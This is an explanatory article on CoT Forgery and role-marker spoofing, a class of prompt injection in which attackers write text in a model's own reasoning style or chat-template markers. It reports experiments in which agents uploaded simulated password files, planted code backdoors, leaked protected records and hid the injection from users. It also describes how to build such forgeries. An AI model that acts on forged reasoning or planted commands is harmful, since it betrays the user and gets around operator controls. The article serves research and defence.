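# Forged reasoning and role markers: why language models trust text that looks like their own thinking

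## How does a language model tell its own words from other people's?

Forged reasoning is text that an outsider writes to look like a language model's own working notes, so that the model treats it as a conclusion it has already reached. Forged role markers imitate the labels that separate one speaker from another in the model's input, so that the outsider's text passes for the user's. Both work against chatbots and against agents, which are language models that software allows to browse pages, run code or send mail. Security researchers classify both as types of prompt injection.

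People seldom confuse their own thoughts with remarks they overhear, because the two arrive by different routes, but a language model receives both by the same route. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single continuous stream that holds the operator's instructions, the user's questions, the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning. The attacks raise the question of whether a model can tell which parts of that stream it wrote, and whether anything could let it check.

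### One question to an agent, seen from both sides

Suppose someone asks an assistant app when the city library closes today. The screen shows the question, perhaps a line saying the app is visiting a website, and then the answer, eight o'clock. By then, the model's version of the exchange contains seven stretches of text.

| Place in the stream | Role | What the stretch contains | Whose words | On the user's screen? |
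|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | Standing instructions, the fact that today is Thursday, a description of a tool that fetches web pages | The app's operator | No |
| 2 | User | The question about closing time | The user | Yes |
| 3 | Reasoning | A note that the library's website should list the hours | The model | No, or only a summary |
| 4 | Assistant | A call to the tool, with the page's address | The model | Perhaps a status line |
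| 5 | Tool | The page's full text: weekday hours, a notice of late opening on Thursdays, menus, a reader's comment | The library, and anyone who can post there | No |
| 6 | Reasoning | The step from "today is Thursday" to "the late hours apply" | The model | No, or only a summary |
| 7 | Assistant | The answer | The model | Yes |

The rows and columns are there for human readers. The model receives the seven stretches of text as one continuous sequence, with short markers between them.

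The model also wrote its share in two separate runs. In the first, the software fed it stretches 1 and 2, and it produced 3 and 4 and stopped. The app then fetched the page, added the text as stretch 5, and fed all five stretches back in to start the second run. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes the general loop, in which the application appends each tool's response as a new message and invokes the model again until the model produces a message that ends its turn. So when the model began stretch 6, it received its own earlier note in stretch 3 as input, just as it received the reader's comment in stretch 5.

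### Tokens, templates and markers

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a numeric id from a fixed vocabulary. The model uses the list of ids to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. The software then picks one entry, adds its id to the end of the list, and repeats the process. An ordinary id doesn't record where a word came from. The word "send" has the same id in a user's request as in a comment at the bottom of a web page, so a standard model has to infer the word's source from the surrounding tokens.

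Early GPT models took unstructured text, and people who wanted a conversation typed the speakers' names themselves. Current systems use a chat template, a fixed set of rules that turns a structured conversation into one token stream. The template puts role markers around each message to show where it begins and ends and which role it belongs to. Usually, one marker opens the message, an ordinary word such as "user" or "tool" names the role, the content follows, and another marker closes the message (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*).

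Anyone could forge a template built from ordinary characters by typing them. Designers therefore make the opening and closing markers special tokens, which are vocabulary entries with reserved ids. A special token is printed as a short word between angle brackets and vertical bars, and text from a user or a web page can contain exactly those characters. A correctly configured tokenizer splits these characters into several ordinary tokens, so the model receives a different sequence of numbers even though the two versions look identical on a screen.

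Reserved markers give a model a simple and reliable way to tell who wrote each part of a text. Edelman and colleagues point out that the model need only find the most recent special token and read the role name directly after it, which a transformer (the standard design of language model) could do with two layers. A forged marker spelled out in ordinary tokens would not affect a model that worked this way. But training does not guarantee that a model will work this way, and they found that spelled-out imitations often succeed.

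The protection also depends on the software around the model, a weakness OpenAI acknowledged from the start. The company released ChatML, its markup for conversations, with the ChatGPT programming interface at the beginning of March 2023 (Rickard, 2023, *ChatML and the ChatGPT API*). The documentation, preserved in a GitHub user's copy (edwardzjl, 2023, *openai's chat markup language*), gives two ways to write a conversation. One is a structured list that keeps the markers separate from the text. The other is a single raw string, which OpenAI labelled unsafe because it "inherently allows injections from user input containing special-token syntax". OpenAI compared the danger to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the program passes them unchecked to the database, which runs them.

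Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, relayed a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who objected to tokenizers that convert input text that looks like a role marker into the marker's real reserved token ID.

OpenAI's documentation was also hopeful. Because ChatML marked the source of each piece of text, OpenAI saw a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve" injections. That hope depended on outsiders being unable to write the markers and on models following them. With careful software, engineers can keep outsiders from writing the markers, but whether a model follows them depends on what it learns.

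Some markers come from the model rather than the template. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a format called Harmony, which divides the assistant's output into channels, one for reasoning and another for the final answer. The model itself generates the special tokens that open the reasoning, close it and begin the answer. Ronacher (2026) explains in *what is reasoning* that a parser then detects the reasoning marker and routes the text after it into a separate stream. Ronacher stresses that the reasoning trace between the markers is just text, in the same vocabulary as the answer.

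### What each role licenses

Role markers indicate how a model should treat text, as well as who produced it. Ye and colleagues describe what each marker is supposed to convey. User text comes from outside, may be hostile, and calls for a response. Assistant text is the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue. Reasoning is the model's own thinking, whose conclusions it should act on. Tool text is outside material that the model should use as information but never obey.

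OpenAI's *Model Spec* has more formal rules for instructions. It ranks sources of authority from highest to lowest: the document's own fundamental rules, system messages from OpenAI, the developer who builds the application, the user, and defaults that context can override. Assistant messages, tool messages and quoted text have no authority. Training a model to respect such a ranking, known as the instruction hierarchy, is one of the main defences against forged text. OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

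A model should sometimes follow instructions in tool text, because OpenAI lets a higher-ranked source delegate authority to it. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page, for example, the agent should follow them. A model could also assign every token to the correct role and still be wrong about who wrote it, because text in the user role doesn't always come from a user. OpenAI's definition covers what end users type and also makes the role "a catch-all" for other data that the model is meant to see, so a developer may paste a stranger's document into a user message.

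### Why a model builds on its reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In a long calculation, it may work out a subtotal early and use it several lines later. Writing the subtotal down would be of little use if the model had to derive it again each time. The library example works the same way. In stretch 6 the model concludes that the late hours apply, and in stretch 7 it gives the time without reconsidering that conclusion. Models sometimes recheck and correct their earlier steps, but a reasoning trace is useful because they can often build on those steps without rechecking them.

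Ye and colleagues write that the purpose of the reasoning role is "to be trusted and executed by later text". An attacker can exploit that trust by forging reasoning. If the attacker instead imitates a user's request, even perfectly, the model still has to decide whether to comply. Forged reasoning can present that decision as already made, which is how CoT Forgery, the attack that Ye and colleagues built, works.

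No rule in the *Model Spec* gives reasoning this power. Its ranking of instructions has no separate entry for reasoning, and OpenAI tells the model not to let lower-level content, "including its own previous messages", change how it interprets higher-level principles. But the ranking only determines which instructions take priority, and a reasoning trace mostly contains conclusions, such as that a request is harmless, that the user has given permission, or that the policy allows an exception. A model can follow the ranking and still go wrong if it starts from a false conclusion about what the ranking permits.

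### The model keeps no record of what it wrote

A language model can't remember writing a token the way a person might remember writing a note. Generating a token leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the only lasting trace is the token itself. Servers do store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid repeating work, but those results follow from the tokens and their order, so they would be the same, apart from rounding, if someone else had supplied the tokens. Any evidence of authorship must therefore lie in the text, for instance in how closely it resembles what the model would have written, or in some extra signal that the serving system provides.

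In many applications, the developer's software stores the conversation and sends all of it back with each new request. OpenAI allows developers to submit any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including "assistant" messages that the model never produced. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, such as showing the model sample answers or moving a conversation from one model to another. The assistant label on an old message therefore shows only that the sender put it there.

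Reasoning can also go to the client and back. The code notes in vLLM's *harmony utils*, part of an open-source program for running models on a server, describe how to handle clients that return reasoning from earlier turns. Models that use Harmony are designed to work without old reasoning once it has led to a final answer, so the server deletes all reasoning before the last final answer in the conversation. It keeps any later reasoning, including the reasoning that led to a tool call still in progress. In the library example, stretch 3 could go to the client's computer and come back before the model wrote stretch 6, and someone in control of that computer could edit it on the way. Some providers prevent this by withholding the raw reasoning, and OpenAI warns developers that they may not receive it.

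A more direct way to attribute words to a model is prefill, which is text that someone else places in the model's own turn for the model to continue. Every answer already continues from a marker that the template puts at the end of the stream to open the assistant's message. Prefill adds content after that marker. A developer might add an opening bracket to get output in a particular data format, while an attacker might add the first words of a reply agreeing to a request, or a whole stretch of reasoning. OpenAI's 2023 documentation ruled out completing partial messages for the time being, but anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the entire stream and can prefill any text.

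CoT Forgery places false reasoning in user or tool text, so a model that read the genuine role markers reliably would not mistake it for its own. Reading markers better cannot help with prefill, which places the false reasoning behind genuine reasoning markers. Those markers correctly label the text as reasoning but don't show that someone other than the model wrote it.

### Terms for attacks and their measurement

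Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted text gains the authority of a more trusted source. In the library example, the reader's comment in stretch 5 might contain an order to the agent, phrased as though the user had given it. Edelman and colleagues call this role spoofing, and note that it exploits the instruction hierarchy, because the model ranks its sources correctly but mistakes which source the text came from. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse, and the attacker is usually the user. The categories overlap when a user pastes in forged reasoning, which is both a jailbreak and an impersonation. Other jailbreaks involve no impersonation, such as inventing a sympathetic story to obtain a dangerous recipe.

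Researchers report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate means little without knowing how often the model would follow the same orders from the real user. Suppose an agent carries out 30 of 100 orders planted in web pages, and also carries out only 30 of the same 100 when the user gives them, because it finds the rest objectionable. The impersonation has then worked about as well as it could, despite the low success rate. Edelman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the success rate for planted orders by the rate for the same orders from the user. Other researchers report the raw share, so percentages from different experiments are often not comparable.

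Three benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, recur in this research. StrongREJECT tests whether a chat model will comply with 313 harmful requests. InjecAgent tests whether agents act on instructions that an attacker has hidden in tool results. AgentDojo gives an agent legitimate tasks in simulated settings, such as an office workspace, where the tool results contain planted instructions.

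## What happens when an attacker writes the model's reasoning for it?

Attackers could imitate a model's reasoning before models had a separate role for it. Many early agents followed ReAct (Yao and colleagues, 2023), a design in which the model repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. These agents often labelled their steps in plain text as "Thought", "Action" and "Observation", so anyone whose text reached the agent could write a line with the same label. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "thought injection" to a 2025 paper on ReAct agents by Nakash and colleagues, who studied how planted thoughts can lead an agent step by step towards a harmful action.

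Reasoning later became a safety measure too. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used to train o4-mini and the gpt-oss models, teaches a model to work through the safety policy in its reasoning trace before it answers. Researchers attacked such safeguards in 2025. *H-CoT* (Kuo and colleagues) targeted the safety reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. *Bag of Tricks for Subverting Reasoning-based Safety Guardrails* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) tampered with the chat template instead, and some of its techniques made the model skip its safety reasoning.

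In CoT Forgery, the model still reasons, but the attacker supplies the conclusion. Ye and colleagues developed the attack in late 2025 for a contest in which OpenAI invited outsiders to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, and it was among the winning entries. Another participant, ndurner, called it a favourite in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* and described it as appending made-up deliberations about an invented policy to the user's prompt.

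Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a security team at the University of Chicago, spent about 15 hours attacking gpt-oss-20b and judged it exceptionally robust to black-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker can only send text and read the replies. They found that the model's reasoning looked much the same across failed jailbreaks, with a simple format and frequent mentions of its "policy". When the model did comply with a harmful request, it sometimes made up a new policy that allowed it. An attacker who forges a note about a made-up policy is therefore copying a mistake the model already makes on its own. Ye and colleagues describe the reasoning of OpenAI's models at the time as terse, full of particular words and heavily focused on safety, and they suspect that deliberative alignment produced this style. If so, training the models to be cautious had the side effect of making their reasoning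 easy to imitate.

### One message and no second try

The attacker in Ye and colleagues' experiments can't see the target model's weights, gets only one user message or one passage in a tool result, and can't revise the attempt after a refusal. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives the harmful request and samples of the target's reasoning style, then forges a passage in that style concluding that the request is permissible. The attack combines the request with the forged passage. Using GLM-4.7 as the writer gave similar success rates.

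Four of the six targets (o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5) hide their raw reasoning from users. The researchers still learned its style from samples, which they got with prompts that made reasoning appear in the visible answer. They also found that several model families reason in such similar styles that one set of samples could serve for all of them.

Their first experiment used the harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The requests succeeded 0–4% of the time without forged reasoning. With it, the success rate passed 80% on gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini, and reached 17–52% on the GPT-5 models. The 0–4% range also includes results for standard jailbreaks, but the researchers took those from OpenAI's model cards. The bare requests are the sounder comparison because the researchers ran them under the same settings as the forged-reasoning attack. An AI judge counted an attack as successful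 only if the answer gave the requested information.

GPT-5 has safety mechanisms that the other models lack, including rule-based checks on reasoning, which may explain its lower rates. The forgeries may also have matched its reasoning style less closely, since most of the targets shared the same style samples.

The second experiment put the forged reasoning in a tool result. The researchers asked an agent with command-line access to summarise a web page. Its workspace contained a file of simulated passwords. They made two poisoned versions of each of 100 Wikipedia pages. One hid a command, written as if by the user, to find the password file and upload it to an outside server. The other added a paragraph of forged reasoning that justified the upload. The command alone worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% of the time on the other five models. With the forged paragraph, the attack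 worked 56–70% of the time across all six models.

Those percentages count attempted thefts, whether or not the file left the machine. The paper's main text defines success as an upload, but according to the appendix, the judge counted any attempt. The paper also doesn't report how often the same agents upload the file when the real user asks them to.

In a transcript from Ye and colleagues, the user tells the agent to be careful not to execute malicious commands embedded in the page. The agent reads the page and notes that uploading secrets is disallowed, but then accepts the exception in the forged paragraph and sends the file.

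### Bad arguments work as well as good ones

The agent experiment compares a command alone with a command plus a justification. This comparison can't show whether a justification succeeds by passing for the model's own thought or by persuading the model. If persuasion explained the effect, better arguments should succeed more often.

Ye and colleagues therefore repeated the StrongREJECT test with absurd forged reasoning. These passages claimed that the request was acceptable because the user was wearing a green shirt, had a lucky coin or owned a dog, or because it was after ten at night. The absurd versions succeeded 60% of the time on average, compared with 63% for the plausible ones. On some models, the absurd versions did slightly better.

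A model that weighed these passages as claims from a stranger should have rejected the green-shirt argument. The researchers conclude that the model acts on the passages without evaluating them, as if it had already reached those conclusions itself. In their later write-up, they add that most jailbreaks weaken as requests get worse, because the model pushes back harder against persuasion, but CoT Forgery is unaffected by how extreme the request is.

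But the near-tie leaves another explanation open. Deliberative alignment trains a model to look for an applicable policy and follow it. A model that had learned to defer to anything phrased as a policy, whoever wrote it, would also accept the invented policy about the lucky coin. To distinguish this from mistaken authorship, an experiment has to keep that policy but change its writing style.

### The same argument in ordinary prose

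The second ablation, an experiment that removes one feature to see what depends on it, removed the style of the target model's reasoning. The researchers had the model that wrote the forgeries put each one into ordinary language, keeping the invented policy and the conclusion but dropping the target's vocabulary and clipped syntax. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop on every model tested. If the models were merely deferring to policy statements, the rate would not be expected to fall this much, because the rewritten passages still state the policy.

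A finer version of the test, on gpt-oss-20b, removed one feature of the style at a time.

| What the researchers changed in the forgery | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% |
| First-person plural pronouns ("we", "us") | 58% |
| The single most characteristic two-word phrase, "The user" | 42% |
| The five most characteristic two-word phrases | 42% |
| Clipped, fragmentary syntax | 26% |
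| The whole style | 10% |

Replacing one two-word phrase lowered the attack's success rate by 19 percentage points, and smoothing the syntax lowered it by 35. The pronouns hardly mattered, which is a little surprising if the model is supposed to be recognising its own voice. The 61% in the first row seems inconsistent with the paper's rate of above 80% for gpt-oss-20b in the main test, so the differences between rows are more informative than the levels.

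Rewriting a passage changes more than its style. The instruction for the full rewrite also told the writing model to avoid repetition, so the plain versions may assert the invented permission fewer times. Charles Ye, replying to a critic online as charlescye, accepted that removing the style "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously" and that this makes alternative explanations harder to rule out. That objection applies less to the one-phrase substitution.

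The critic was Mogford, a professional red-teamer (someone paid to attack systems to find their weaknesses), who had rebuilt the experiment on a single consumer graphics card. Across 16 harmful requests to gpt-oss-20b, forgeries in the reasoning style succeeded 75% of the time and plain rewrites 25%. The difference is in the same direction as in the original experiment, but the sample is tiny. Mogford also used the same rewriting instruction, so the replication can't show what else the rewriting changed. Mogford disputes the paper's account of what causes the effect, and that dispute depends on measurements made inside the model with role probes.

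### Warning the model

An operator who knows about the attack might warn the model about it. The researchers tried this after publication and reported the outcome in an online discussion. They added a system prompt telling the model to look out for fabricated or manipulative user messages, especially spoofed reasoning, and then ran CoT Forgery on ClearHarm, another set of harmful requests.

| Model | Success without the warning | Success with the warning |
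|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 96% | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 83% |

The models often acknowledged the warning in their reasoning but then failed to recognise the forgery. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had accepted the instruction but couldn't tell which text it applied to. This is consistent with the agent transcript, where a caution from the user didn't help either.

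This was a quick experiment that used one wording of the warning and the three models that had done worst in the original chat test. It didn't include GPT-5, which resisted better to begin with. In the same discussion, charlescye acknowledges that models explicitly told to look for injections can get somewhat better at resisting them, but says it is unclear whether they perceive roles better or just spot suspicious-looking text.

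### Other developers and newer models

All six main targets came from OpenAI, and their shared style of reasoning could have made them unusually easy to imitate. An appendix by Ye and colleagues tests the same attack on three models from Chinese developers. It succeeded 92% of the time on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on MiniMax-M2. These results make it unlikely that the flaw is peculiar to OpenAI's models, but they don't show how much the forged reasoning added, because the appendix gives no success rates for the same requests without it.

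These models date from 2025. The best evidence on newer ones comes from Illendula and colleagues, who ran two studies on open-weight models released in 2026. In the first, they put a fictional financial company's customer records in the system prompt, with rules against disclosing them, and sent requests accompanied by short fake thoughts, such as one stating that the model had already verified the user's identity. The models refused every request sent without a fake thought. Across 6,000 attempts with fake thoughts, GLM-5.3-Flash leaked some protected data in 8.6% of runs, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in 11.2% and Qwen3.8-27B in 11.7%.

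Those rates are far below the ones for OpenAI's 2025 models, but the forgeries were also much cruder. The researchers kept them brief and generic and didn't try to match any model's style. The scoring also favored the attacker, since a run counted as a leak if a single complete entry from the records appeared anywhere in the output. In about a fifth of the leaks, it appeared only in the reasoning trace. Sometimes a model concluded that it was probably under attack but still copied the protected data into its reasoning.

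The second study is closer to CoT Forgery. Researchers planted text in a business document that an agent had to summarise. The text was meant to make the agent either open a connection through which an attacker could steal secrets or insert a backdoor into a code repository. The researchers openly asked each model to do the malicious task and recorded its reasoning. They then tested each model with a version of its own reasoning, the other model's reasoning, and a version written as ordinary instructions to the agent, each with and without typed markers of the kind that enclose reasoning. They ran every condition 50 times and read each transcript, counting an attack as successful only if the agent completed it.

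| Planted text | MiniMax-M2.5, with markers | MiniMax-M2.5, no markers | GLM-5.2, with markers | GLM-5.2, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | 42% / 50% | 8% / 10% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2's reasoning | 20% / 14% | 6% / 2% | 16% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

*In each cell, the first figure is for stealing secrets and the second for the backdoor.*

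MiniMax-M2.5 never obeyed the ordinary instructions, but it completed the same attacks in nearly half the runs when the planted text reproduced its own reasoning between markers. Another model's reasoning was less than half as effective. Both results support the claim that models trust planted text more when it sounds like their own reasoning.

The results with imitation markers complicate that claim. The forgeries in the OpenAI experiments relied on style, but MiniMax-M2.5 mostly resisted text in its own style until it was wrapped in markers. The secret-stealing attack succeeded against GLM-5.2 in at most 16% of runs, and the model never completed the backdoor when the planted text was its own reasoning. How much a forgery gains from style and how much from markers evidently varies between models, so a result on one model is a poor predictor of the result on another.

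Illendula and colleagues also point out a flaw in their design. Reasoning recorded from a model doing the task contains the model's own plan as well as its style, so MiniMax-M2.5 may have followed the planted text partly because the steps suited it. The ordinary instructions also framed the theft differently, as a security training exercise. A cleaner test would write the same plan in several styles.

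The successful forgeries were also harder for the user to notice, because an agent that mistakes an injection for its own reasoning usually doesn't warn the user. When the planted text was MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning with markers around it, 71% of the final answers in the secret-stealing runs and 68% in the backdoor runs didn't mention it. That fell to 2% when the planted text was an ordinary instruction with markers around it.

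Imitating the style of a model's reasoning may matter less when the forged text is planted somewhere the model already trusts. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes attacks that plant false reasoning in an agent's stored memory. Some of the forgeries had no telltale phrases and implied in ordinary language that a safety check had already been done. They succeeded 98–100% of the time on GPT models and 44% of the time on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The paper infers that the threat grows as models improve. Three models, all now old, are weak evidence of a trend, but the result does show that an agent can accept a false conclusion written in plain prose if it reads it in its own notes. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found the same weakness in two closed models from 2026, GPT 5.6 Sol and Opus 4.7, which acted on malicious reasoning that researchers had planted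 in the encrypted blocks meant for the models' own reasoning.

### Models that have learned to be suspicious

OpenAI learned of CoT Forgery early because the attack came out of its own contest. By June 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that the leading closed models could mostly resist it, but gave no success rates for those models. They say the models have learned to distrust their own reasoning and reject a forgery with comments that it doesn't sound like their thinking.

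That clearly helps users, but Ye and colleagues regard it as the wrong kind of defence. A model that can't tell where a passage came from has to check its own reasoning as well as outsiders' text. The researchers expect this to use up some of the model's capacity and still leave attackers free to search for wordings that pass. They also expect it to make oversight harder. Developers read reasoning traces to learn why a model acted as it did, and a trace explains less if the model no longer reliably acts on the conclusions in it. In the online discussion, charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks has already pushed models in this direction. The researchers haven't measured these predicted effects on the models that now resist the attacks.

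Illendula and colleagues propose a separate classifier that screens documents and tool results for text resembling the deployed model's reasoning. It would check text as it enters from outside, so it could leave the model's genuine reasoning alone. But it would still judge by style, and would have to let through innocent documents that read like someone thinking aloud. The researchers also advise organisations to limit what they disclose about which models they run, because an attacker who knows the model can collect samples of its reasoning and copy them.

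## Why does a model take forged text for its own thinking?

Forged reasoning works far better in the target model's own style than in ordinary prose. This could be because the model mistakes the passage for its own reasoning, or it may correctly register that the passage came from a user or a web page and act on it anyway. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, separate such failures by reading the model's reasoning trace. A model may overlook an instruction, rank the instructions wrongly (sometimes because it credits one to the wrong source), or rank them correctly but not follow that ranking. Reading the trace helps less with a successful forgery, because the model may build on the false conclusion without mentioning where it came from. Ye and colleagues therefore used the numbers the model computes while reading to look for which source it attributes the text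 to.

### Reading a role from the activations

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These depend on the token and on the text before it, so the same word has different activations in a question and in a recipe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If a probe this simple can tell two groups of tokens apart, their activations must differ in some consistent direction.

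In real conversations, role markers and writing style go together. User markers surround questions and requests, while reasoning markers surround text that sounds like analysis. A probe trained to identify roles from these conversations could therefore score well just by recognising the style. If it then classified a forgery as reasoning, that would show only that the forgery is written like reasoning, as the attacker intended.

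Ye and colleagues removed this confound by keeping the words constant:

1. They took 250 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, from two large collections of web text that contain no chat-style instructions.
2. They made five copies of each passage and enclosed each copy in the markers of a different role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool.
3. They ran all 1,250 copies through the model and recorded the activations of the passage's own tokens, leaving out the markers.
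4. For each layer, they trained a probe to predict from a single token's activations which role's markers surrounded it.

The word "barbecue" in one of these passages appears in all five copies with the same words before it, so the probe can't infer the role from the word or its context. Only the markers differ, so the probe can learn only how they affect the activations. Some chat templates put the reasoning inside the assistant's turn, which pushes the final answer further along the stream, so the researchers added random filler to the other copies to even out the positions.

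The finished probe gives each token five probabilities that add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability for reasoning the token's CoTness:

CoTness(t) = P(CoT | hₜ)

Here t is the token and hₜ stands for its activations at the chosen layer, usually one in the middle of the model. Userness, Toolness, Assistantness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. The researchers accepted a probe only if it identified the markers around new web text and the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

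### One conversation with three sets of markers

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b had reasoned and answered as usual. The researchers fed the same words back to the model three times: with the correct markers, with no markers, and with everything inside one user message. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to the role each piece of text originally had.

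| Markers in the input | Reasoning text: CoTness | User text: Userness | Assistant text: Assistantness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 74% | 96% |
| None | 83% | 75% | 92% |
| All marked as user | 85% | 82% | 92% |

With the correct markers, the user's words averaged 3% on CoTness and the assistant's 5%, so the probe separated the roles well. Removing the markers barely changed the scores, even though the probe had learned only the markers' effects and should have had nothing left to detect. When the markers labelled everything as user text, the reasoning still scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness.

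Ye and colleagues conclude that reasoning markers and a reasoning style change the model's activations in the same direction, and that style has the larger effect when the two conflict. An attacker who copies the style can therefore produce much the same internal signal as the genuine markers do.

Despite this result, the model may still be keeping track of the real markers. A probe reads one direction among thousands, and another direction might separate genuine reasoning from an imitation. The markers also remain in the stream, where later layers can look them up. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) trained probes on four open-weight models to distinguish text marked as system, user, memory or retrieved document. The probes reached 97.5–100% accuracy and fell to chance when the markers were removed, so they relied on formatting. But their accuracy was already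 close to its maximum at layer 0, before the model had done any real processing. They may show only that the markers are in the input, which is little evidence that the model uses them.

The tomato conversation is a single example, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on 200 conversations and four open-weight models. They took messages from real users, had each model write its own replies, and enclosed the whole conversation in tool markers. An agent is in the same situation when it reads a command planted in a web page.

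| Model | Userness of user text, correct markers | Userness, tool markers | Toolness, tool markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

In the tool condition, the markers lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points, whereas a model that relied on them would have put it near zero. Relabelling had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which kept 85–98% Assistantness. The pattern held from the early layers to the late ones, and text without any markers often scored between the correctly and incorrectly marked versions. The markers therefore have a small effect, but the model judges mostly by the text.

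Some of the cues are very small. In gpt-oss-20b's chat template, reasoning begins immediately after a marker, so an opening "The" has no space before it and gets a different token id from a mid-sentence "The". Only the version without the space raises CoTness strongly.

For the system role, the main cue is position. Ye and colleagues removed the markers from conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly marked system prompt 100 tokens into the stream. That prompt scored about 5% on Systemness, while unmarked text at the beginning scored close to 100%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had already found in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, by studying model behaviour, that models fine-tuned to separate system from user text often relied on closeness to the start or the type of task instead of the role itself.

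### Does the confusion predict successful attacks?

If role confusion explains CoT Forgery, forged passages should score high on CoTness, and those that score highest should succeed most often. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b with the StrongREJECT requests. The forged passages averaged 79% CoTness even though they were in user messages. The model's own reasoning averaged 68%, perhaps because an imitation uses more of the typical phrases than real reasoning does. After the researchers rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose, CoTness fell to 29% and Userness rose from 3% to 63%.

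CoTness also starts low and climbs as a forged passage continues, which suggests that the model accumulates evidence about who is speaking. The researchers speculate that this could help explain why very long jailbreaks work, but they didn't test the idea.

They then sorted all 626 attempts, one styled and one plain forgery for each request, by the CoTness of the forged text. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest, with a nearly steady rise between them. Attack success also fell along with CoTness when the researchers removed single features of the style. CoTness was 75% after they replaced the pronouns, 65% without the phrase "The user", 60% without the five most typical phrases, 42% with smoother syntax and 20% after a full rewrite.

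Users don't share one style that an attacker could imitate or remove, so the researchers needed a different method to study ordinary prompt injection. They kept a single command, to find a password file and upload it, and varied the text around it in 212 ways. In some versions they wrote that the next words came from the user. In others they imitated the message headers of other companies' chat templates, presented the text as tool output, or surrounded the command with filler. They placed these versions in web pages that gpt-oss-20b had to summarise, and measured the Userness of the command alone.

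The command was the same in every version, but its Userness depended heavily on the text around it. Only 24% of the versions attributed the command to a user, but every version in the top 5% by Userness did. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time in the lowest Userness group and 70% of the time in the highest.

Announcing "this is from the user" might help an attack for reasons unrelated to Userness, so the researchers fitted a regression that controlled for the role each version claimed. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01 on the log-odds scale. Among versions claiming the same role, an increase of 10 percentage points in Userness was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success.

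*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), by researchers at a security company, found a related pattern in two newer models. They adapted the role probes to measure Systemness and compared 2,000 injections per model with 1,000 harmless inputs. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On Qwen3.6-35B, the role score's AUROC was 0.822 for successful attacks and 0.631 for failed ones. On Gemma-4-26B, the figures were 0.802 and 0.757, a much smaller gap.

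A score based on how far the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, had moved away from the user's task did better, reaching 0.949 and 0.887 for successful attacks. Gupta and Tembey suggest that signals closer to the point where the model forms its response carry more information about whether an attack will work. On that view, the role a model assigns to a passage matters, but there are other steps between assigning the role and obeying the passage.

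### Cause and correlation

Ye and colleagues propose that a forgery's style makes the model misjudge the text's role, and that this misjudgment makes it comply. Their rewriting experiment supports two parts of this explanation. They controlled which version of each forgery the model received, so the rewriting caused the changes in both CoTness and attack success.

The evidence that CoTness leads to compliance is correlational, because the researchers measured CoTness but didn't vary it independently of the text. Style could raise CoTness and separately make the model comply. For example, a familiar style might lead the model to continue towards an answer without attributing the passage to anyone. The data from the 626 attempts can't rule this out. Styled forgeries score high on both CoTness and success, and plain ones score low on both, so combining them would produce a rising curve even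 if CoTness had no influence.

The agent experiment gives somewhat stronger evidence, since the regression compares versions attributed to the same role. But those versions still differ in format and punctuation, which might affect the outcome in other ways, such as by making the command stand out from the page.

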